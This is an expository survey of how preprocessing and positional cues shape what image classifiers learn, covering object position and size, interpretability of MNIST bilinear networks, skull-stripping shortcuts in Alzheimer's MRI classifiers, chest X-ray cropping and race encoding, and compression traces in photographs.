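| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
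|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Size matters much more than position. When objects keep their own background, accuracy drops by 9 points if the smallest object is moved to the corner, and by almost 27 if a central object shrinks from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth. Position hardly matters for the largest objects, so Szabó and Horváth's 7% looks like an extreme case. Some of the size effect must come from lost detail, since a small object has fewer pixels. The background matters most when the object is small, so the network evidently relies on it in those cases.

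Position has a larger effect when the background strongly suggests another class. Fatima and colleagues pasted animals, mostly dogs, onto backgrounds, such as canoe scenes and basketball games, that a network could still identify with the main object removed. When the animal filled a quarter of the image, the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, fell from 45.4% with it in the centre to 17.0% with it in the corner.

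Augmentation did not reliably reduce a network's dependence on position, and in one case increased it. Training with a modern mixture of alterations raised a ResNet-50's score on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. But for the largest objects on random backgrounds, the network trained without augmentation scored 46.6% in both the centre and the corner, while the one trained with it scored 45.1% in the centre and 36.4% in the corner. The mixture included blending images and erasing parts of them, which may not teach a network that an object can be anywhere.

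Training on the missing cases worked better. Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images for every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects against random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6% when they were in the centre and from 6.8% to 54.5% when they were in the corner.

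## Digit features read from weights and retrained under noise and shifts, 2023 to 2026

Interpretations of a digit network's weights are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a task with a known answer. Casper sorted the MNIST digits into two groups by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network to reproduce the grouping, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network.

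Casper later explained the rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It compared each digit with a target image, a handwritten 1, and added up the differences pixel by pixel. Digits with a very small or very large total went into one group, and the rest went into the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge by finding units that detected the target image and others that detected its negative. They tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between images that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Casper had also published the target image as a hint and later regretted it, because one person then found the rule just by playing with the model.

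The correct answer in this task depends on the digit's position. If the target image is pure black and white, a digit pixel with value x adds 1 − x to the total where the target has ink and x where it is blank. Apart from a constant, the total is therefore the digit's ink outside the target's strokes minus its ink on them. Moving the digit changes this total, so a network that ignored position could not learn the rule.

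In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear MLP on a version of the same task. They recovered the target image from its weights, without the hint or the dataset, although their method doesn't work on Casper's original network. They describe the rule as cosine similarity, which measures how closely two patterns match regardless of their strength. This is similar to Casper's sum of differences but not identical, so reading the weights revealed the right image but didn't settle the exact formula.

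Ordinary digit labels don't provide a known mechanism against which to check an interpretation. In January 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer classify MNIST.

### Turning a layer into pictures

When a unit in a bilinear layer multiplies its two weighted sums, the result is a sum of terms, each containing the product of two pixel values. The score for a digit adds up many such units, so it has the same form, which mathematicians call a quadratic form:

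score = xᵀQx.

Here x is the list of pixels and Q is a table with one entry for every pair of pixels. For an MNIST image that would be 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, far too many to read. Pearce and colleagues therefore use eigendecomposition, a standard operation that rewrites the same score as

score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is an eigenvector, a pattern with one weight per pixel that can be drawn as an image. The product v·x measures how well the input image x matches this pattern. The eigenvalue λ determines how much the squared match counts for the digit, or against it if λ is negative.

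For example, suppose a score is the product of two pixels, x₁x₂. Its decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

One eigenvector has equal weights on the two pixels and adds to the score, and the other has opposite weights and subtracts from it. If both pixels have full ink, the terms are 1 and 0, so the score is 1. If only one pixel has full ink and the other has none, the terms are ¼ and −¼, so the score is 0.

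The actual networks first convert the pixels linearly into a few hundred numbers. Pearce and colleagues decompose the next layer and translate the eigenvectors back into pixels. Because the first step is linear, the resulting pictures together still describe the exact computation.

Because the response is squared, reversing every sign in an eigenvector changes nothing, so the colours have no fixed meaning. An image produces a strong response if its ink falls on the positive parts of the pattern or on the negative parts, but ink on both cancels out.

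### What the digit pictures show

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large enough to matter. In their earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

Many of the top eigenvectors resemble a whole digit, and others emphasise part of one. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each at a slightly different position, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones respond to features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. For a 4, the strongest negative eigenvector covers a stroke that would turn it into a 9. Anthropic's team had found only whole-digit templates, but it looked for features in the activations of ReLU networks, so the two results don't conflict.

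Some decisions depend mainly on the negative eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 whose positive scores for 5, 6 and 8 were about equal. The network classified it as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered that score least, much as the pruned network of 2020 identified digits by ruling out others. They also examined a 2 that the network misclassified as a 7. Its flat top and steep slanted stroke matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2. This suggests that the network responds to the strokes of a 7, at least where centring usually puts them, but the evidence is a single image.

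The pictures change little between training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and compared their top eigenvectors. The cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. In the earlier paper, they matched each eigenvector to its closest counterpart and found a similarity of about 0.9 for roughly the top five per digit.

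This is good evidence that the patterns aren't accidents of the starting weights. However, every run used digits centred by the same program, so a pattern that depended on the centring would recur just as reliably.

### Weights at the edge of the frame

Pearce and colleagues found large weights near the edge of the frame in networks trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting). These weights formed patches that don't resemble any part of a digit.

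The training images constrain the weights least at the border. A first-layer weight on a pixel that is blank in every training image keeps its random starting value, because training adjusts each weight in proportion to its pixel's value. Ordinary test images seldom reveal this, since they are usually blank there too.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed the general case of training data that never varies in some directions. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained only in the first layer. Weights in the directions where the data doesn't vary stay at their starting values, so the network remains sensitive to changes there. They proved that, under stronger conditions, a small change in such a direction can flip the network's answer. Using smaller starting weights or a sufficiently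 strong penalty on squared weights makes the network more robust to these changes.

The guarantee about flipped answers doesn't cover MNIST. For a network with 32 hidden units, it would require more than 13,000 missing directions, and the images have only 784 pixels. But the sensitivity result needs only one missing direction, which a pixel that is always blank provides.

The strong patches more likely come from pixels that only a few digits reach, since leftover random values would look like speckle. If a pixel has ink in only three training images, a network can use that pixel's weight to correct its answers on those three without affecting the others. The resulting weight helps with those images but isn't reliable for new ones.

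Centre-of-mass centring creates some of the pixels that rarely contain ink, because it pushes lopsided digits into the margin, some much further than others. Bounding-box centring would leave a four-pixel border with no ink, so the weights there should be speckle at most. Some pixels just inside the border would still rarely contain ink.

The loss function also affects the weights near the edge of the image. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared cross-entropy loss with a loss based on the distance between an image and a class's weights. In a one-layer MNIST model, the distance-based loss made the edge weights almost exactly zero, which cross-entropy did not, with the same accuracy. Weights at blank pixels have no effect on the calculation with cross-entropy, but they do affect the distance, because a weight of 2 there puts the class further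 from the image than a weight of 0 does.

### Why noise cleans the pictures

Pearce and colleagues removed the patches by adding a different random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, to every pixel each time the network saw an image.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose a linear network predicts a number y as the weighted sum w·x, and training minimises the squared error. Add independent noise ε with variance σ² to each pixel. On average, the squared error becomes

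(w·x − y)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …).

The terms that mix the noise with the original error average to zero, leaving the original error plus the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. A weight on a blank pixel can't reduce the original error, but it now adds to the total, so training shrinks it to zero.

The same calculation shows what happens to rarely inked pixels. Suppose a pixel has full ink in a share p of the images and is blank in the rest, and that without noise its best weight would be a. Leaving everything else fixed, training with noise minimises p(w − a)² + σ²w², which gives

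w = a × p/(p + σ²).

Pearce and colleagues trained some of their networks with noise of standard deviation 0.15 and 0.3. At those levels, the simple model keeps the following shares of the original weight:

| Share of images with ink at the pixel | Noise of 0.15 | Noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 96% | 85% |

Noise therefore removes the weights that the fewest images support and leaves those on the main strokes almost unchanged. A bilinear network trained with cross-entropy doesn't follow this formula exactly, but noise on an edge pixel still makes its scores fluctuate if that pixel has a weight, and training discourages such fluctuations.

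Removing the weights did not reduce accuracy. In the earlier paper, which added noise at every layer, accuracy on held-out digits rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. This supports the view that the patches came from overfitting.

Turning random pixels fully black or white lowered accuracy and gave less interpretable pictures than Gaussian noise. Perlin noise, which changes smoothly across the image, did worst and did not remove the overfitting, probably because it adds almost the same random number to neighbouring pixels. If the weights of two neighbouring pixels are 1 and −1, the noise nearly cancels, so the network can keep both weights with little increase in training loss.

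### Masks confined to the edge

To test whether the edge weights could change a network's answers, Pearce and colleagues made masks, faint patterns that can be added to any digit. They calculated each mask directly from the eigenvectors, without running the network or training anything. A single eigenvector makes a poor mask because it also partly matches the patterns for other digits, so they took the ten most important positive eigenvectors and calculated a mask that would activate one of them without activating the other nine.

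For a network trained without noise, the researchers restricted the mask to outer pixels that had ink in less than 1% of the images. Adding the mask lowered accuracy and made the network misclassify more digits as the chosen digit. Masks with the same values in a random order had weaker effects. The arrangement of weights at the edge therefore matters, and its effect can be predicted from the eigenvectors alone.

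These weights hardly affect ordinary test digits, which seldom have ink there, so the test score doesn't reveal the weakness. A gradient-times-input heatmap would also miss it, since blank pixels score zero, but reading the weights exposes it in this case.

The masks also make shift tests harder to interpret. Moving a digit puts ink on pixels that were almost always blank in training, where an unregularised network has arbitrary or overfitted weights. Some errors on shifted digits may come from those weights rather than from the network using position to tell the classes apart. Repeating a shift test on networks trained with and without noise could help separate the two causes.

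### Retraining on shifted, rotated and blurred digits

Pearce and colleagues also retrained their networks on altered digits and redrew the eigenvectors. They shifted digits by up to seven pixels in each direction, about as far as a digit can go without losing important parts.

Shifting the digits made the features broader and smoother. The patches near the edge also became smoother but didn't disappear. Random shifts spread the ink over more of the frame, but the outermost pixels still have ink less often than the middle ones, so the model can still overfit there. Unlike noise, shifts don't directly penalize every weight.

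Large shifts also split single features into several similar eigenvectors, each at a different place in the frame, so the retrained network had a higher effective rank (the number of important eigenvectors) than the original. This would be expected of a network without convolution, since a shift of up to seven pixels either way allows 15 positions along each axis.

The splitting shows that the original feature was tied to a place. One feature of the network trained on centred digits would be more accurately named "ink where the top stroke of a centred 5 usually lies" than "the top stroke of a 5", which is the name someone who had seen only that network might have chosen.

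Rotation had a similar effect, and the features became broader as it increased. Pearce and colleagues studied this on the 5, because a 0 looks much the same after a small turn. Blurring the digits made the features somewhat smoother but otherwise changed little. Without added noise, the networks still overfitted near the edge in both cases.

They also tried other forms of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not prevent the overfitting even when it switched off more than half of them. Adding noise to the activations inside the network had no measurable effect.

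Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, had a different effect from input noise. Pearce and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the square of the summed absolute values by the sum of the squares, which estimates how many entries in a list matter. For the list 1, 1, 0, 0, the result is 2²/2 = 2. They applied this measure to the pixels of each eigenvector and to the eigenvalues.

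In the measurements in the paper's appendix, noise concentrated the eigenvectors on fewer pixels but increased the number of important eigenvectors. Weight decay reduced that number but had little effect on the eigenvectors themselves. The main text contradicts the noise result, stating that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but the measurements seem more reliable.

In the linear model above, input noise and a penalty on squared weights are equivalent, so that model can't explain why they differ here. They may differ partly because weight decay works slowly. With the paper's standard settings, each step shrinks a weight by at most a thousandth, and the shortest training runs have about 600 steps. At the end of such a run, a weight on an always-blank pixel would still have more than half its starting value.

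None of these experiments changed the centring rule. Random shifts make a digit's exact height less informative, but they start from digits already centred by ink, so the average 7 still sits lower than the average 1. There seems to be no published comparison of the weights of networks trained under the two centring rules. The method of Pearce and colleagues would suit one well, because the similarity between repeated runs shows how much the pictures vary when the preprocessing stays the same.

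### Reading a clean feature as a concept

A picture that looks like a digit does not by itself show that the network has a concept of that digit, because how clean the picture looks depends partly on how the network was trained. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that a network trained with both noise and weight decay was as accurate as one trained with neither, but had much tidier features. They note that many different sets of weights give the same performance. A tidy picture therefore shows one of many possible solutions, and the researchers chose a training method that favours tidy ones.

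Noise may also make a real positional cue harder to find. The foot of a 7 reaches rows that a 1 doesn't, but only about a tenth of the digits are 7s and their feet end in different places, so a pixel in those rows might have ink in only a few per cent of the images. According to the table above, noise of 0.3 would leave about a third of the weight on a pixel with ink in 5% of images. If the features of a network trained with noise don't include the blank band above a 7 or its low foot, that is therefore only weak evidence that a network trained without noise would lack them too.

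A clear picture of a single eigenvector can still be misleading. In the earlier paper, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to three images of a 4. The strongest negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the frame, so it probably cancels this response. Looking only at the positive eigenvector would give a wrong idea of what raises the score for a 1. Another eigenvector for the same digit contains 1s with different slants in its positive and negative parts, which is possible because squaring removes the sign of the response.

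If each digit occupied only one quarter of the frame, Pearce and colleagues would expect single eigenvectors to contain unrelated features for all four quarters. Centred digits avoid this problem because they all appear in the same place. Centring therefore makes the features easier to read as well as tying them to a position.

### Street numbers and a recogniser built from outlines

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a network with three bilinear layers. They trained it on greyscale versions of SVHN, a dataset of photographed street numbers. It classified about 85% of the test images correctly, about two percentage points less than a comparable ReLU network. A linear model classified only 23% correctly, so one fixed template per digit is not enough for these photographs.

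The weights of a network with several layers are harder to draw than those of a single layer, because each layer multiplies together the outputs of the layer before it. Dooms and colleagues ranked the internal dimensions by importance and could discard about 70% of them without losing accuracy. In the first two layers, most of the remaining weight was on products with a constant. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so they could trace the important patterns in the last layer back to the pixels, which produced a recognisable digit for each class. The patterns in the first layer included edge detectors and rough digit shapes.

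This shows that the approach isn't limited to one layer or to clean black-and-white digits. It is weaker evidence about what these networks learn by default, because Dooms and colleagues trained their networks with input noise and weight decay. The digit shapes are again patterns at fixed places in the frame.

*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (Erden, July 2026) describes a recogniser that uses position explicitly. It learns without gradients, one image at a time. It traces a digit's outline and records the points where the outline changes direction, along with their relative positions. For each class, it gradually removes the parts of these structures that don't recur. Erden argues that anyone can understand the resulting models by drawing them over a digit.

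To classify a digit, the system looks for the learned structures in it. It then compares the position of each matched point with where that point usually lies in the structure's own class and in images generally, so a structure adds more to its class's score when it appears in the usual place. Erden notes that using absolute position "suits centred MNIST" and measures how much it hurts performance when the test digits are shifted without retraining.

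| Shift in pixels | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| −3 | 80.7% | 69.8% |
| −2 | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| −1 | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| 0 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 73.6% | 42.9% |

These are averages over ten training runs, on digits that form a single connected shape with the expected number of loops, which make up about 85% of MNIST. Shifts of one pixel hardly change the accuracy, but a vertical shift of four pixels can halve it.

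Vertical shifts do more damage than horizontal ones, which Erden attributes to the geometry of digits. Centring by ink may contribute, since it places top-heavy digits lower in the image. If positive vertical shifts point downwards, as is usual for image rows, moving digits down is also worse than moving them up. That would fit a system that mistakes a lowered 1 for a 7. But moving a 7 down four rows also cuts off part of its foot if it reaches row 26, and these explanations are hard to tell apart without separate results for each digit.

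Erden suggests that a version using only relative positions would require changing the final scoring step but not the learning. That may not entirely remove the dependence on position in the frame, because the search for a matching structure also starts with the points closest to their usual positions. A drawing of the learned structure over a digit shows which turning points the system found, but not how much their positions in the frame contributed to the score.

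## Brain scans, chest X-rays and compressed photographs, 2021 to 2026

Medical scans usually go through more preprocessing than handwritten digits, and a mistaken belief about what a network learned from them can do more harm. One common step for magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain is skull-stripping, in which a program blanks out everything around the brain. According to *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025), this removes tissue such as the skull, the scalp and the dura mater, a membrane that covers the brain. It also gives the brain a sharp edge against a black background, at a position the program sets. In the review's example, the program cut off a little too much near the surface of the brain.

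Another common step is registration, which fits each scan to a template brain. Linear registration moves and turns the whole head, and sometimes resizes it. Nonlinear registration also stretches and squeezes small regions to match the template. Like centring a digit, both kinds put corresponding parts in roughly the same place in every frame.

### A suspicion about the edge of the brain

In 2021 Tinauer, Heber and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz trained networks to distinguish 130 people with probable Alzheimer's disease from 375 healthy people. They reported in a conference abstract, *Increasing Feature Sparsity in Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Relevance-Guided Deep Learning*, that such networks "might learn from features introduced by the skull stripping algorithm". Accuracy was 79% to 81% on full scans and 79% to 86% on skull-stripped ones, depending on the registration.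 They described the groups as age-matched, but the healthy people were on average more than five years younger. Healthy brains also shrink with age, so age may account for some of the accuracy.

The group's full paper, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), closed most of that gap. It compared 128 patients with 290 controls, and the two groups' average ages differed by less than a year. All the scans came from one scanner. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients and on controls.

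| Registration | Full scans | Stripped scans | Full scans, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Skull stripping raised accuracy by about five points. It also moved most of the heat in the heatmaps from the scalp and skull to the surface of the brain, where the stripping program had created new edges.

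The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to three numbers per scan: the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities deep in the brain). This model reached 82.0%, as good as the best network trained on stripped scans. The volumes did not come from the masks used for stripping, so the model could not have used the edges that the stripping program produced. The networks may therefore have learned little beyond brain volume.

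For the last column of the table, Tinauer and colleagues trained networks to place more relevance inside the brain. At every training step, they computed a relevance heatmap and added a term to the loss equal to minus the relevance inside a brain mask. If the relevance sums to 1 and 60% of it lies inside the mask, the term is −0.6; at 90% it is −0.9. Because the total is fixed, moving relevance into the brain also takes it away from the skull. These networks received full scans, which don't have the artificial edge, and their relevance lay in deep tissue next to the ventricles.

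The heat's location inside the brain isn't independent evidence, because the training optimised for it and the researchers kept only networks with at least 90% of the heat there. But the training rewarded heat at the brain's surface equally, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the heat moved so deep. The accuracies are probably a little too high, because the researchers had no separate test set and chose the standard networks by their accuracy on the same held-out scans they used for the reported results.

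### Eight versions of the same scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion more directly in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 controls from the multi-hospital Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, and matched the groups by age and sex. They kept all scans of one person in the same set, so a network could not do well on the test by recognising people from the training data.

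They registered every scan nonlinearly and made a stripped copy of each. They then converted both versions to black and white, making each voxel (a 3D pixel) white if it was brighter than a threshold and black otherwise. In this type of scan, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and fluid is darkest. The lowest threshold, 13.75% of the typical brightness of white matter, kept the most brain tissue and left something close to a silhouette. At 27.5% the networks began to use the ventricles as well, and at 41.25% they also used the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

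With three thresholds and the original greys, this made eight versions. The researchers trained the same small convolutional network on each, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. These are the average accuracies, which varied by about four or five points between runs:

| Version | Full scans | Stripped scans |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
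| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% across the preprocessing conditions for the stripped scans but was not stable for the full ones, although the paper's summary describes it as stable. The researchers compared every other version with the stripped grey-scale scans, run by run, and 120 of the 600 differences remained statistically significant after correction. The three lowest-scoring versions, all full scans, account for 100 of those.

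Among the stripped scans, a network given images with every shade of grey removed could match the 81.6% accuracy of one given the grey-scale images. Alzheimer's disease alters the contrast between grey and white matter, but the first network never received that contrast, so the grey-scale network's accuracy alone cannot show whether it had learned to detect the change.

Because this test retrains the network, it shows only that the greys are unnecessary. A network that received them could still have used them, and the heatmaps give some evidence of whether it did. In the network trained on stripped grey-scale scans, most of the heat lay at the tissue boundary. Its heatmaps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the stripped black-and-white versions, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of the full scans. The near-silhouettes gave the closest match, although they contain the least detail.

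Other similarity measures give less clear results. On two of them, the heatmaps for the full scans at the lowest threshold match the grey-scale network's heatmaps better than those for two of the stripped versions do. The paper also gives no correlation between repeated runs on the same images, so it is hard to tell how close 0.58 is to the best possible value. The evidence that the network uses the outline is decent, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses other features too.

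The two near-silhouette versions show most clearly what stripping adds. They are identical inside the brain, voxel for voxel, yet accuracy is 62.5% with the rest of the head included and 78.1% without it. Stripping may have helped by removing irrelevant detail. It may also have added information, because the program made its mask from the original grey-scale scan, and the mask can restore an outline that the threshold had merged with its surroundings.

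One result fits less well with the paper's emphasis on skull stripping. Full scans at the highest threshold reached 78.0%, seven points more than unthresholded full scans and about the same as the stripped near-silhouettes. Discarding information therefore helped even without skull stripping. Perhaps this small network, with 0.3 million weights, does better when a few strong edges dominate the image. Tinauer and colleagues had also tuned its design on the stripped grey-scale scans, which may have put the full scans at a disadvantage.

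In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2025), skull stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%. The paper concludes that removing the skull makes the model focus on relevant anatomy. That may be true, but an outline added by stripping could produce the same rise, and the two accuracies don't show which explanation is correct.

### Shrinkage or the stripping program

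One could object that the brain's outline is a valid cue, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use measurements of its volume. A network that has learned to recognise a smaller brain has learned a real sign of the disease, much as the low foot of an MNIST 7 reflects the digit's top-heavy shape.

Tinauer and colleagues partly accept this. They describe volume as a well-established feature that stripping steers the network towards, but object that the network neglects subtler tissue changes. They can also point out that the full scans contain the same shrunken brains, yet the networks trained on them did ten points worse. Stripping evidently makes the outline much easier to use, but that doesn't make the outline misleading, because a good preparation step should make real signs easier to find.

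The registration complicates the objection, because stretching every brain to fit the template should remove much of the difference in outer shape and leave less real shrinkage visible in the outline. But Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear registration does not fully correct for shrinkage, which varies from region to region. In 2022 they had thought it rather implausible that the networks were responding to thinning of the brain's surface, because the thinning is small compared with the overall shrinkage and the enlarged ventricles.

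A more troubling possibility is that the stripping program makes different mistakes on patients and controls. Fennema-Notestine, Ozyurt and colleagues (2006) compared four automated methods in *Quantitative evaluation of automated skull-stripping methods applied to contemporary and legacy images* and noted that performance may depend on a person's age and diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stripping can be biased. If a program cut one millimetre deeper into patients' brains than into healthy ones, the outline would reveal the diagnosis even in a patient whose brain had not shrunk. Using the same program for every scan, as the 2025 review of brain datasets recommends, would not prevent this, just as using one program for every digit did not prevent the blank rows above a 7.

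The 2025 experiment can't separate shrinkage from such errors, because all the stripped versions used masks from the same program. Someone could give the trained networks scans stripped by another program and see whether the diagnoses changed. Someone could also retrain the networks on registered scans cut with one fixed mask in the shape of the template, so that the artificial edge would be the same for everyone. If accuracy stayed near 82%, the networks would not need an individually drawn edge. If it fell, the individual edge mattered, though it might have mattered because it reflected real shrinkage.

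The title's claim that stripping induces shortcut learning goes somewhat too far without a test of this kind, because the comparison of the eight versions does not show the networks failing under changed conditions. It does show that networks can diagnose about as well from a near-silhouette as from a detailed scan, which is reason enough not to assume that they use information from the tissue.

In *An unexpected confounder*, Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) give independent evidence that brain shape can mislead. They found that networks used shape to classify scans from different databases even when it had no clinical relevance, so disease-related shrinkage could not justify using it. If a study took its patients from one database and its controls from another, and brain outlines differed between the two, a network could appear to diagnose the disease while recognising where each scan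 came from. The finding does not separate errors by the stripping program from any real differences in head shape between the people in each database.

Standard procedures often stop at linear registration. Dauchelle and colleagues propose adding a deformable registration that aligns the contours of the brains, and they report that this removed the effect of brain shape on their classification. Tinauer and colleagues also registered their scans nonlinearly, but their networks still seemed to use the edge of the brain. The results may differ because aligning contours targets the outline itself, while general registration also has to match everything inside it.

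In Alzheimer's disease, the remedy of matching every outline would also erase real shrinkage at the surface. Registration can also introduce artefacts, and Tinauer and colleagues cite earlier work on brain ageing in which networks trained on nonlinearly registered scans responded to them. They suggest this may be why their guided networks did better with linear registration (86.2%) than with nonlinear (83.5%), although results varied by about six points between parts of the data.

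### Cropping the lungs in chest X-rays

Preprocessing can also be a remedy for shortcuts. Earlier studies found that networks can infer a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. A network trained to diagnose diseases might therefore use race as a shortcut and misdiagnose some groups more often. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested whether three simple operations could reduce this risk.

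Lung masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains both lungs and leaves everything inside it unchanged. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) divides the image into small tiles and spreads out the brightness values in each to bring out local detail.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases using about 34,000 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They tested it on other X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and on about 52,000 from another collection, CheXpert. To measure how much the network had encoded about race, they froze it and trained a read-out to predict race from its responses. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

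| Preparation | Race, same collection | Race, other collection | Diagnosis, same collection | Diagnosis, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On the other collection, masking reduced the race score most but also considerably reduced diagnostic performance. Cropping reduced the race score about half as much, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, and CLAHE changed little. Sutariya and Petersen therefore recommend cropping. They also note that cropping avoids the abrupt edges a mask creates, which a network could exploit, a concern that also applies to skull-stripping.

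Cropping lowered the read-out's score for race only on CheXpert. If cropping had removed information about race from the network, the score should have fallen on MIMIC-CXR too. Sutariya and Petersen used CheXpert only for evaluation, so the read-out was trained on MIMIC-CXR. Its lower score on CheXpert may mean that the network still encoded the information, but the read-out's training transferred less well. That could still be useful, but it is a weaker result than a network that encodes less about race.

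The race score also did not predict how evenly the network performed across racial groups, which Sutariya and Petersen measured as the average difference in diagnostic score. On the other collection, cropping narrowed this difference from 0.078 to 0.068, but masking, which had reduced the race score most, left it at 0.079. CLAHE narrowed it to 0.071 without lowering the race score. On the original collection, cropping widened the difference slightly. The classifier may not use the racial information that a read-out can recover, as with position in convolutional networks. Sutariya and Petersen point to earlier work in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet, which suggests that the diagnostic networks relied on race little, if at all.

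They had also reduced the risk of bias by using only frontal views, keeping one image per patient and training with augmentation. Cropping might have a larger or different effect in a less careful study.

In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masks that fitted tightly around the lungs also consistently lowered performance, probably because they removed useful context. Looser masks did less damage. But the study split its data by image, so X-rays of one patient could be in both the training and test sets. If a network can recognise a patient by something outside the lungs, such as the shape of the shoulders, this overlap would favour the unmasked images and make masking look more harmful than it is.

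Masking and cropping rely on the unwanted evidence lying mostly outside the lungs. This is doubtful for race because, in earlier work, a network could predict race from the image's histogram alone, a count of how many pixels have each brightness. A histogram contains no positions, so there is no particular region to cut away.

### Traces spread over the whole picture

JPEG compression produces a similar cue in ordinary photographs. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each, so its traces can appear anywhere in the picture. Stojnić and colleagues deliberately linked compression to class in their experiment, but they also found weak links in unaltered image collections. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between class and compression was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version.

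Networks trained on the larger version encoded more about how an image had been processed, and that information affected their answers more. The two versions differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the association itself causes the effect. Camera settings leave traces too. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on selections of these pictures with stronger or weaker links between topic and camera settings. Stronger links made the networks more sensitive to the camera.

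Researchers tested whether compression affects a network's answers by classifying each test photograph according to the labelled photographs with the most similar representations in the network. In one arrangement, labelled photographs of the right class had the same compression as the test photograph, and all the others had a different one. The second arrangement reversed this. A network unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects its answers. This difference grew as compression and class became more strongly linked in the training images.

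In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, a read-out could identify the compression setting well from the early and middle layers but less well from the deepest ones. In a network trained with a strong link, the read-out kept improving with depth. The first network seems to discard most of the compression trace before producing its answer, while the second seems to retain it.

Augmentation that randomly changed colours, blurred images and converted them to grey during training made a network less sensitive to both compression and camera type. Its accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, though training on grey images might help with sketches for other reasons. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to networks that were already trained, and the layer learned to hide the JPEG setting. This also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera, so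 the networks seem to pick up a broad family of faint traces.

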